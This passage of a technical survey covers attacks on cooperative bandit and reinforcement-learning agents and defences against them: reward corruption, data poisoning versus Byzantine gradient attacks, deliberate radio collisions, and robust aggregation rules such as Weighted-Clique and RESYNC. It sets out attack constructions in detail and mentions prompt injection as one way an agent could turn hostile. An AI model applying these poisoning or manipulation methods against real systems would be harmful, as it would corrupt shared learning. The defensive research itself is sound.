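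A deceived agent cannot do everything a Byzantine agent can, because it still explores its assigned arms, reports its true number of pulls and sends everyone the same report. Its regret also counts, and a guarantee against Byzantine agents may not cover that regret. This makes no difference in RCLB, because the server chooses the arms for all agents. In a network, each agent chooses its own arms and may rely on its own false rewards. Hu and colleagues' DeMABAR algorithm protects deceived agents by letting them discard their own reports.

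### How one deceived agent can mislead the others

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits*, show that deceiving one agent can be enough to mislead a whole group. They mainly attack CO-UCB, an algorithm in which agents share every reward and choose arms by applying UCB to the pooled records. The attacker sees all the rewards but alters only those of one agent, after that agent has chosen its arm.

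The attacker applies the method of Jun and colleagues to the pooled records, keeping every other arm's average reward at least Δ₀ below the target arm's. Since an arm's UCB bonus shrinks with every pull by any agent, together the agents pull each non-target arm at most on the order of log(T)/Δ₀² times.

Each agent therefore pulls the target arm T − o(T) times, where o(T) grows more slowly than T. The attacker alters rewards by a total of order K log T, however many agents there are. The deceived agent is honest throughout, but the false rewards spread because the other agents add them to their own averages. Some other algorithms rely on a leader to do most of the exploring, so the attacker only has to deceive the leader.

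Suppose 20 servers pool their records, use UCB1's bonus and each serve a million visitors. If the attacker keeps A's pooled average at 0, the servers show A about 136 times in total, or about seven times each, and show B to everyone else. The attacker alters the rewards by a total of about 75, as in the attack on a lone server, but the servers lose nearly two million clicks.

This attack would not work on real clicks, though. When all 20 servers show A in a round, the 19 undeceived servers collect about ten clicks, so the attacker would have to give the deceived server a reward of about −10 to cancel them out. The theorem allows this because it doesn't limit the size of an alteration. If every reward has to be 0 or 1, the attacker can only erase the deceived server's own clicks, which lowers A's pooled average from 0.55 to about 0.52, and the servers would still prefer A. The attacker would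 have to erase the clicks on A at four of the 20 servers to bring the average down to 0.44, just below B's.

Even if an attacker can alter one server's rewards without limit, the attack works only if the servers pool their data. If they instead took the median of their 20 separate averages, one deceived server could barely change the result. Checking the servers' honesty would not stop the attack, because the deceived server is honest and would pass.

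### When agents have different arms

The attack can require much more corruption if some agents cannot pull every arm. Suppose a third product, C, has a click rate of 0.35. One server sells all three products, while another sells only A and B. The attacker wants the first server to show C. The second server cannot show C, so it keeps showing A or B and passing on genuine clicks. The attacker has to keep altering these records to make both products look worse than C, so the total corruption grows in proportion to T.

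Even if the attacker only wants every server to choose something other than its best product, this can require just as much corruption. Suppose the first server sells only A and B, and the second sells only B and C. The attacker has to move the first server from A to B and the second from B to C. But once the first server shows B to nearly everyone, it keeps sending the second server genuine clicks on B, so the attacker can mislead either server with little corruption, but not both.

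Zuo and colleagues generalise this to a test that removes the best arms of two agents from both of their sets. If either agent then has no arms left, the attacker cannot mislead both while keeping the total change to rewards at o(T). In their experiments, 20 agents each had five of the 20 arms. The attack searched for a large group in which no two agents conflicted in this way, and altered the rewards of only a few of its members. Over 100,000 rounds, the misled agents had linear regret, while the average change to rewards per round fell towards zero.

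The attack requires little corruption only if the agents stop pulling the arm it has discredited, because they then receive no genuine rewards that could correct the average. A group can increase the corruption required by continuing to test arms that look bad, as BARBAR does. This is less effective against a Byzantine agent, which has no limit on its total corruption. If it can report rewards of any size, it can cancel out the genuine ones indefinitely.

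### Does sharing multiply the corruption?

In the attack on CO-UCB, the amount of corruption the attacker needs stays the same as the group grows, while the damage increases. Shi (2026) argues in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* that this amplification depends on what the agents send each other. Each reward in the paper is a vector of measurements, such as speed and reliability, which the agents combine into one score, but the argument is the same when a reward is a single number.

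Shi multiplies the corruption of each observed reward by the number of separate estimates that use it. The sum of these products is the effective corruption, C_eff. The group's regret is at most of order √(KMT) + C_eff, ignoring logarithmic factors. The table compares three ways of sharing, with an example of 20 agents and a budget of 1,000.

| What agents share | Estimates that use each reward | Effective corruption | Example |
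|---|---|---|---|
| Every reward | M | MC | 20,000 |
| Totals and pull counts for each arm | 1 | C | 1,000 |
| Names of recommended arms | 1 | C | 1,000 |

The difference between sharing rewards and sharing totals is doubtful. An agent that receives every reward can add them up to get the same totals and averages it would have if the others had sent totals. With the same bonus, it would choose the same arms and have the same regret. The counts differ only because Shi treats the agents' identical averages as M estimates in one case and as a single shared estimate in the other.

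The paper also gives a lower bound of order MC for agents that share every reward, but the proof works only if the adversary can exceed its corruption budget C. The adversary has to hide a gap of C/(8T) between two arms, which it does by falsifying that fraction of the better arm's rewards. The agents may pull this arm up to MT times, so the expected corruption can reach MC/8, which is 2.5 times the budget with 20 agents.

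In simulations with 5, 10 and 20 agents, regret grew roughly M times as fast with C when the agents shared every reward. The bonus in Shi's algorithm may be the reason. It includes the effective corruption, so agents that share every reward explore more even though their averages are no worse.

Counting estimates can also understate the damage, because an agent that sends only the name of an arm passes on no false rewards but may pass on a false conclusion. For example, in the leader-based algorithm of Liu and colleagues, one deceived agent can lead the whole group to a bad arm, and the group's regret bound contains MC. The damage depends on how many agents act on the same evidence, regardless of whether they receive it as rewards, averages or recommendations.

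### What verified rewards restore

No algorithm can prevent linear regret when the adversary can corrupt a fixed share of all rewards, so Shi gives the group a limited number of verified observations, which the adversary cannot alter. The shop might, for example, check some visits against a second, secure log. An agent must decide before it sees a reward whether to verify it, so that the verified rewards are a fair sample.

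When an agent recommends an arm, it can attach a certificate, a confidence interval for the arm's mean based only on verified rewards. Once one arm's interval lies entirely above all the others, every agent switches to that arm permanently. Separating the intervals this way takes on the order of K log(KMT)/Δ² verified observations, where Δ is the smallest gap. The group's regret bound then no longer depends on C.

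For 20 servers with a million visitors each and a 1% chance of error, the interval formula requires about 18,200 verified showings of each product, or 36,500 in total, which is about 0.2% of all showings. If the servers do these first, they use about the first 1,800 visitors to each server. In Shi's simulations with heavy corruption, regret fell sharply once the number of verified observations passed the threshold, but agents that sent recommendations without certificates could still mislead each other.

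The certificates work because deceived agents report verified rewards truthfully. A Byzantine agent could make up a certificate. To prevent this, the secure log would have to sign each verified reward so that the other agents could check where it came from.

### The same distinction in distributed training

Machine learning researchers have studied a similar problem in distributed training, where several workers with their own data train one model through a server. The model is a vector of parameters, and a loss function measures how badly it fits each example. At each step, the server sends out the current parameters, and each worker computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss on its data increases fastest. The server combines the gradients and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

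A worker with poisoned data follows the training procedure but computes its gradients from false examples, much as a deceived agent learns from false rewards. A Byzantine worker can send any vector as its gradient. Researchers also call this a gradient attack.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that under certain conditions the two threats are equally powerful. They consider personalised federated learning, in which each user n trains a personal model θ_n, and a global model ρ connects the users. Training minimises

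Σ_n [L_n(θ_n) + R(ρ, θ_n)],

where L_n is the loss on user n's data and R is a penalty that grows with the distance between the personal and global models.

The theorem is about where the global model ends up. If a user can steer it to a chosen target with false gradients, then the user can also bring it as close as desired to that target with false data, and vice versa. The proof assumes that

- the loss functions are convex,
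- the server's step size is constant,
- the false gradients settle down to a fixed vector, and
- a user who supplies enough data generated by some model ends up with a personal model close to it, whatever data the others supply.

Linear and logistic regression satisfy the last condition. To turn a gradient attack into data poisoning, the attacker works out which personal model would produce the final false gradient, then generates many examples and labels them with that model. Training on these examples produces roughly that model, which pulls the global model to about where the false gradients would have pulled it.

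The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits, with a target model that labels each digit as the next one. An attacker with 2,000 false examples succeeded against honest users with 60,000 examples in total. In this test, R was proportional to the squared distance between the models, so a user could pull on the global model with unlimited force. When R was proportional to the distance itself, which limits the pull, the gradient attack failed.

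### Why Byzantine workers can still do more harm

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, find that Byzantine workers can do more harm than poisoned data. They measure generalisation error, the difference between a model's average loss on new examples and on its training examples. They bound it using uniform stability, the most that the loss on any example can change when one honest training example is replaced.

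In their setting, the workers' datasets are fixed before training starts, and the losses are convex and smooth, with gradients of norm at most G. The server uses a robust rule called SMEA. If f of the M workers may misbehave, SMEA averages the subset of M − f gradients with the smallest spread. The table gives the instability that misbehaving workers add, omitting constants and a factor for the size and number of steps.

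| Number of misbehaving workers | Byzantine workers | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| f < M/3 | At most √(f/(M − f)) | f/(M − f) |
| M/3 ≤ f < M/2 | At least √(f/(M − 2f)) | f/(M − f) |

A bound on instability gives only an upper limit on generalisation error, so Boudou and colleagues also construct a problem in which generalisation error is proportional to instability. In this problem, a Byzantine attack causes a larger generalisation error than any data poisoning, by a factor of order (M − f)/√(f(M − 2f)). With 15 workers, this expression is 2 for f = 5 and about 3 for f = 7. In a simulation with 15 workers, the Byzantine attack did more damage for every f from 1 to 7. It is not known whether Byzantine workers are worse by more than a constant factor when f is below M/3.

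The attack in the proof exploits disagreement between honest workers. Suppose the model has a single parameter, and half of the honest workers send G while the other half send −G. With 15 workers and f = 5, the Byzantine workers send 2G, so SMEA groups them with the workers that send G and discards those that send −G. The Byzantine workers also watch the honest messages, which change slightly if someone replaces one honest training example. When they see that change, they switch to huge values that SMEA discards, so one changed example leads to a very different model. A worker with poisoned data cannot do this, because its gradients cannot exceed G and it has to choose its false data before training starts.

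This does not contradict the equivalence theorem, in which the attacker can tailor its false data to everyone else's data. The stability analysis compares two training runs whose honest data differ in one example, and the poisoned data must be the same in both. Even if each run has a poisoned dataset that would match the Byzantine attack, there may be no single dataset that matches it in both. The two results also concern different algorithms. Boudou and colleagues point out that the equivalence theorem does not cover training with a robust rule such as SMEA.

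A robust rule alone does not create the difference, though. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, study a server that uses a trimmed mean. They measure how far the final loss of the honest workers is above its minimum. Poisoned data can force an excess loss of order

(f/M) · ζ²/μ,

where ζ measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ from one another and μ how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The trimmed mean keeps the excess to the same order against Byzantine workers, provided f stays a fixed proportion below M/2.

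Boudou and colleagues explain that this kind of error depends on how accurately the server estimates the gradient at each step, and that both threats can distort that estimate equally. Generalisation error also depends on how the misbehaving workers respond to changes in the honest data, and Byzantine workers can respond more freely.

### How far these results apply to bandits

None of these theorems covers bandits, in which agents choose what to observe and regret depends on the true means of the arms. The 2024 paper is the closest, because its honest workers draw new examples at every step, just as bandit agents receive new rewards, but generalisation error does not correspond directly to regret.

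Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider fixed datasets in which a share p of every worker's examples may be false, in addition to the f workers whose data may be entirely false. The excess loss is then of order

(f/M) · ζ²/μ + p · σ²/μ,

where σ² is the variance of the gradients within a worker's data. If all honest workers have the same data, ζ is 0 and the f fully poisoned workers cause no lasting error, but the false examples spread over everyone's data still do. The pattern is the same for a median over bandit agents with identical arms.

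For bandits with a server, the lower bound of Mitra and colleagues, of order α√T, also applies when a share α of the agents is honest but receives false rewards. The Byzantine agents in their proof only send believable records of rewards, and an adversary could feed the same records to honest agents. Since RCLB keeps regret to order α√(dT) in large groups, the worst-case regret with lying agents is higher than with deceived agents by at most a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. This comparison assumes that the adversary can rewrite all the rewards of the deceived agents. With a smaller budget, it may do less harm.

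The gap that Boudou and colleagues found may matter less for bandits in which all agents face the same arms. Their attack needs honest workers who disagree strongly, but the reports of honest bandit agents converge as they collect more rewards. Honest agents can keep disagreeing if the same arm has different mean rewards for different agents, as in the model of Demirel and colleagues. Byzantine agents in a network also have advantages that the training results do not cover, such as the ability to send different reports to different neighbours.

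Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let a worker prove that it computed its gradients from the data it committed to at the start, without revealing those data. A similar proof might stop a bandit agent from inflating its pull counts or sending its neighbours contradictory reports. A Byzantine agent could then do little more harm than a deceived one. But the proof would confirm only that the agent processed its recorded clicks correctly, so the group would still need a robust rule or verified rewards in case the clicks were false.

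## Agents that act in the same environment

Two radios that transmit on the same channel at the same time interfere with each other, so one device's choice can destroy another's reward. In all the earlier models, an agent's choice of arm did not affect the other agents' rewards, and a Byzantine agent could do harm only through its messages. When agents act in the same environment, a Byzantine agent can also do harm through the arms it chooses, even if it sends no messages.

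### Collisions on purpose

In a multi-player bandit, H honest players share K channels, with K at least as large as H. Each player picks a channel in every round. A player alone on its channel receives the channel's reward, but players that pick the same channel collide and get nothing. Regret is how much less the group earns than it would with one player on each of the H best channels and no interference.

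*Attacking Multi-Player Bandits and How to Robustify Them* (Mahesh, Rangi and colleagues, 2024) adds attackers who deliberately collide with honest players. Here C is the number of rounds with these collisions. The attackers want to do as much damage as possible with few collisions, like unlicensed users of a radio band who risk heavy penalties for prolonged interference.

Suppose three channels deliver a message with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Two honest radios on the best two deliver 1.5 messages per round on average. An attacker picks one channel at random and occupies it for C rounds. If it picks the best channel, the radios can deliver at most 0.9 messages per round on the other two. If it picks the second-best, they can deliver at most 1.2, and if it picks the worst, they can still deliver 1.5. Averaged over the three choices, they lose at least 0.3 messages per round, or 3,000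 when C is 10,000. For H honest radios and K channels, the same argument gives a lower bound of C · Δ · H/K on the expected loss, where Δ is the difference in mean reward between the H-th best channel and the next one.

Although the attackers are agents, this limit is proportional to C, like the limit for corrupted rewards, because a collision changes the reward itself. The attack is worse than feedback corruption in one respect. A learner that already knew the best arm would lose no true reward to falsified feedback, but the two radios lose messages even if they know all three probabilities and can see where the attacker is. An honest majority does not remove the loss either, because agents cannot clear a jammed channel by comparing reports.

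### How RESYNC keeps the players in step

Honest players in this problem have no separate way to communicate, so some algorithms have them collide on purpose to send each other bits. A collision means 1 and no collision means 0. Attackers can easily disrupt such a scheme. Mahesh and colleagues show that a single attacker needs only on the order of log T collisions to make the regret of several existing algorithms grow in proportion to T.

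Their own algorithm, RESYNC, uses the fact that an attacker can turn a 0 into a 1 by colliding with the recipient but cannot undo a collision between two honest players. It therefore uses 1 to mean "explore again". Attackers can fake this signal but never suppress it. The players proceed in epochs of equal length:

1. While exploring, they rotate through all K channels in a fixed order, so that no two honest players meet. They ignore rewards from rounds with a collision.
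2. A player that had a collision, or has too few clean samples of some channel, signals the others to explore again.
3. If there is no such signal, the players rotate over the H best channels for the next epoch. In its last H rounds, they treat any collision as a signal to go back to exploring.

An attack can leave some players exploring while others use the best channels. Further signals between the two groups ensure that all of them explore in the following epoch, whatever the attackers do. Each hostile collision can therefore spoil only a limited number of epochs. For C of at least 1, regret is at most of order

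C · (H³ + KH log(K²T)/Δ²).

Mahesh and colleagues call this optimal in its dependence on C, up to logarithmic factors, but each collision can cause the loss of many messages. In the example with two radios and a million rounds, an epoch lasts 4,474 rounds. Suppose the attacker collides with one radio in the last two rounds of an epoch in which both used the best channels. That radio starts exploring while the other stays on the best two channels, so they often collide with each other and lose about 0.65 messages per round. In the next epoch both explore and lose 0.3 messages per round. In total, the one hostile collision leads to the loss of about 4,200 messages.

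An attacker that repeats this whenever the radios recover needs about 75 collisions to destroy more than 300,000 of the 1.5 million messages. RESYNC's advantage over the older algorithms appears in longer runs, because an attacker needs on the order of T/log T collisions to cause linear regret against RESYNC, compared with log T against the older algorithms.

The regret caused by attackers falls sharply if players can tell whether they collided with an attacker or with another honest player, because attackers can then no longer fake signals. In some radio networks, acknowledgement signals let players tell the difference. A variant for this setting, called RESYNC2, explores in short epochs of 2K rounds and does not explore again once it has finished. The part of its regret bound that depends on C is of order KHC, without the factor log(T)/Δ². RESYNC2 also needs less information in advance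 than RESYNC, whose players must know how many honest players there are and must each have their own number.

Both algorithms require players to notice collisions. Without that information, players can't tell a collision from a reward of zero. *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (2026) considers this case with honest players and an adversary that sets the channels' rewards in advance. The adversary can keep a channel at zero indefinitely, which hides any signal sent there. The paper still achieves regret of order √T, although earlier researchers had conjectured that regret must be at least of order T^(2/3). *Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits Robust To Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies deliberate collisions when each channel's quality differs from player to player.

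### Learning with states, on separate copies

A Markov decision process (MDP) extends the bandit by adding states. An episode has L steps. At each step, the agent sees the current state, chooses one of K actions and receives a reward. The environment then draws the next state from a distribution that depends on the current state and the action. A policy specifies an action for every state and step. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step. In the online shop, an episode could be one visit and the state the contents of the visitor's basket, so the product shown now also affects later purchases.

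In *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), each of M agents explores its own copy of the same MDP and reports to a trusted server. A Byzantine agent cannot affect another agent's copy, so it can do harm only through its reports.

States do create a new difficulty for the server. It can tell agents how often to pull an arm, but not how often to reach a state, so some agents have much more data than others on a given state and action. A robust rule should give these agents more weight, but a Byzantine agent can claim any amount of data. The server therefore combines reports with a routine called Weighted-Clique:

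1. Each agent j reports an average x_j and the number of samples n_j behind it.
2. The server reduces every count above the (2αM + 1)-th largest to that value.
3. It puts a confidence interval around each average, using the reduced counts.
4. It finds the largest set of agents whose intervals all share at least one point.
5. It averages the reports of those agents, weighted by the reduced counts.

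Suppose that five of the shop's servers report on a product with a click rate of 0.55 and that one of them is Byzantine, so α = 0.2. The central server reduces all counts to the third-largest, which is 400. With a 5% chance of error, it gets these intervals:

| Server | Showings reported | Reduced count | Average | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 400 | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.63 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.62 |
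| 3 | 400 | 400 | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| 5 (Byzantine) | 1,000,000 | 400 | 0 | −0.08 to 0.08 |

The first four intervals overlap, so the central server drops the fifth report and estimates 0.549. If the Byzantine server reported a less extreme value, such as 0.42, its interval would overlap with all the others, so the central server would keep the report and its estimate would fall to 0.519. But the intervals narrow as the honest servers collect data, so a false report must then be closer to the honest ones to be accepted.

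The reduction in step 2 also discards 500 genuine showings from server 1. Chen and colleagues prove that some such loss is unavoidable. Even if a few honest agents had unlimited data, no method could use it to reduce the error to zero, because the server cannot distinguish them from dishonest agents that claim to have as much.

### Regret and communication of Byzan-UCBVI

The full learning algorithm, Byzan-UCBVI, applies UCB to an MDP. The server works backwards from the last step of the episode, estimating the expected reward plus the value of the next state for each state and action. To do this, it sends the agents its current estimates of the next states' values. Each agent adds these to the rewards it observed and reports the average, and the server combines the reports with a variant of Weighted-Clique. The server then adds a bonus for the remaining uncertainty and selects the action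 with the highest total in each state. All honest agents follow the resulting policy until the next update, which keeps their sample counts similar, so the server discards little data.

With S states and T episodes, the total regret of the honest agents is at most of order

(1 + α√M) · L²S√(KMT),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Dividing by M gives (α + 1/√M) · L²S√(KT) per agent. The factor (α + 1/√M) is the same as in the bound of Mitra and colleagues for linear bandits. Adding states therefore does not change how the benefit of cooperation depends on the Byzantine fraction, as long as each agent has its own copy.

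The theorem requires α to be at most (1 − 1/M)/3, which is equivalent to having at least 3f + 1 agents when f are Byzantine. As in Robust Fed-SEL, this allows for Byzantine agents that stay silent, since Weighted-Clique needs data from at least 2f + 1 agents.

An agent requests an update when its count for some state, action and step has doubled since the last update. The server accepts a limited number of requests from each agent, so Byzantine agents cannot overload it. The total number of updates is at most about MSKL log₂ T, which is about 12,000 for ten agents, five states, three actions, four steps and a million episodes. Each update takes one exchange per step of the episode, and agents send only averages and counts, not their raw data.

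Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm, Byzan-PEVI, that learns from existing records and subtracts the bonus for uncertainty instead of adding it. With only existing records, the server cannot send agents to explore neglected states. If fewer than 2αM + 1 honest agents have records for a state that a good policy would visit, the guarantee allows a loss there that does not shrink, no matter how many records those agents have.

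### What filtering can repair in a shared state

Suppose the agents are robots in one warehouse, where each robot's movements change the conditions for the rest. If a Byzantine robot falsely reports that an aisle is clear, the others can outvote it, but if it parks in the aisle, they may be unable to pass even when they all know where it is. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) points out that screening messages cannot undo an action that has already changed the shared state.

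Filtering can also fail to correct what the honest agents believe. If the Byzantine robot blocks a door whenever another robot approaches, all the honest robots will truthfully report that the door is usually blocked. The median report will be the same, even though the door would work without the attacker. The honest reports all contain the same error, as they do when an adversary corrupts everyone's rewards. The team therefore needs a policy that still works reasonably well when one member acts against it.

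### A Bayesian game over hidden types

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, train a team to withstand a Byzantine member. All cooperative agents receive the same reward, and each sees only part of the shared state. At the start of an episode, each agent has a hidden type, cooperative or Byzantine. An attacker controls the Byzantine agent's actions for the whole episode. The paper assumes that at most one agent is Byzantine, but the others do not know which.

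The team could choose a policy that does best on average over all possible types, before seeing how anyone behaves. Li and colleagues call this an ex ante solution. They argue that it can be too cautious, because an agent has to guard against teammates who have given it no reason for suspicion. In their ex interim solution, each agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the others during the episode and chooses the best action given those beliefs. It can then work closely with some teammates and rely less on others.

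They prove that, in the long run, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante one against a worst-case adversary. The proof assumes that the agents' beliefs converge to the true types, but they may not converge if the Byzantine agent behaves exactly like a cooperative one until it can do serious damage. Bayes' rule also requires knowing the other agents' policies. The agents don't know these after training, so a neural network estimates each agent's beliefs from what that agent has seen and done.

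During training, the adversary's policy adapts much faster than the team's, so the team always faces nearly the worst attack on its current behaviour. This procedure converges to an ex interim solution under certain technical conditions, but with no guarantee of how quickly.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simple matrix game, a food-gathering game on a grid, and a StarCraft II battle of four units against three. After training a team, they kept its policy fixed and trained a new adversary to control each member in turn. The method did better than all the others they tried and about as well as a version that knew the true types. It did not noticeably reduce performance when all agents cooperated.

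In the StarCraft battle, a Byzantine unit could defeat teams trained with some of the other methods by walking away. Two teammates followed it, leaving the last one to face three opponents alone. With the ex interim method, the remaining units kept concentrating their fire and protecting damaged teammates. Averaged over a range of attacks and faults, its reward was about 6% higher than that of the other methods in the first two games and 25% higher in StarCraft. The agents had trained against adversaries in simulation, where the types were known, so these tests do not show how a team would learn while under attack.

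### Learning while under attack

Sun and Wang study Byzantine agents that act in the same environment as the other agents. A central planner assigns an action to every agent at each step. An unknown but fixed set of agents is Byzantine. These agents see the whole plan and may replace their own actions before anyone acts. The planner sees the reward and the next state, but not which actions the agents carried out. As one example of how an agent could become Byzantine, the paper gives prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a language model reads.

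The paper measures a policy by its security value, the expected total reward the policy guarantees whatever the Byzantine agents do. Security regret is the sum, over all episodes, of the gap between the best possible security value and that of the chosen policy.

This measure differs from the one used for RESYNC. In the example with three channels, suppose a third radio is Byzantine and sees the plan for the other two. If those two use the best two channels, the Byzantine radio jams the better one and 0.6 messages per round get through. No other fixed plan guarantees more, so the security regret is zero, but the radios deliver 0.9 fewer messages per round than the 1.5 possible without an attacker. Low security regret means the team has learned to do as well as it can under attack, which may still be much worse than it could do without an attacker.

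Sun and Wang prove that random choice can help in this setting only if the attacker has to act without seeing the choice, as with corrupted rewards. If the third radio has to choose its channel without seeing the plan, the other two can use the best two channels with probability two thirds and the worst two otherwise. They then deliver at least 0.7 messages per round on average, whichever channel the third radio jams.

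Security can be impossible to learn when the attacker holds back. Suppose that a burglar can reach only one of a building's two doors. Each night, agent 1 locks one door, and agent 2, which is Byzantine, may tip off the burglar. A burglary happens only if agent 2 tips him off and agent 1 has locked the wrong door. If agent 2 never tips him off, no burglary happens, and the planner cannot learn which door he can reach, even if it knows that agent 2 is Byzantine. Whatever the planner does, in one of the two possible cases it leaves the reachable door unlocked on at least half of the nights on average. Its security regret over T nights is then at least T/2, even though nothing has been stolen.

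The guarantee therefore includes a term D for how much less harmful the actual attacks were than the worst possible ones. With K now the number of joint actions, expected security regret is at most of order

L²S√(KT) + E[D],

ignoring logarithmic factors. If the Byzantine agents always respond in the most harmful way, D is zero and the planner learns to protect the team. If they hold back, the team may remain vulnerable, but its actual rewards are still covered. On average, they fall short of the best security value by at most the first term, however the Byzantine agents behave. The planner never has to identify the Byzantine agents to achieve this.

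The paper's results are theoretical, and the constants are large. For the building with two doors, the first term falls below the trivial bound of T only after more than five million nights. The algorithm also has to solve a difficult optimisation problem in every episode, and Sun and Wang do not give an efficient way to solve it.
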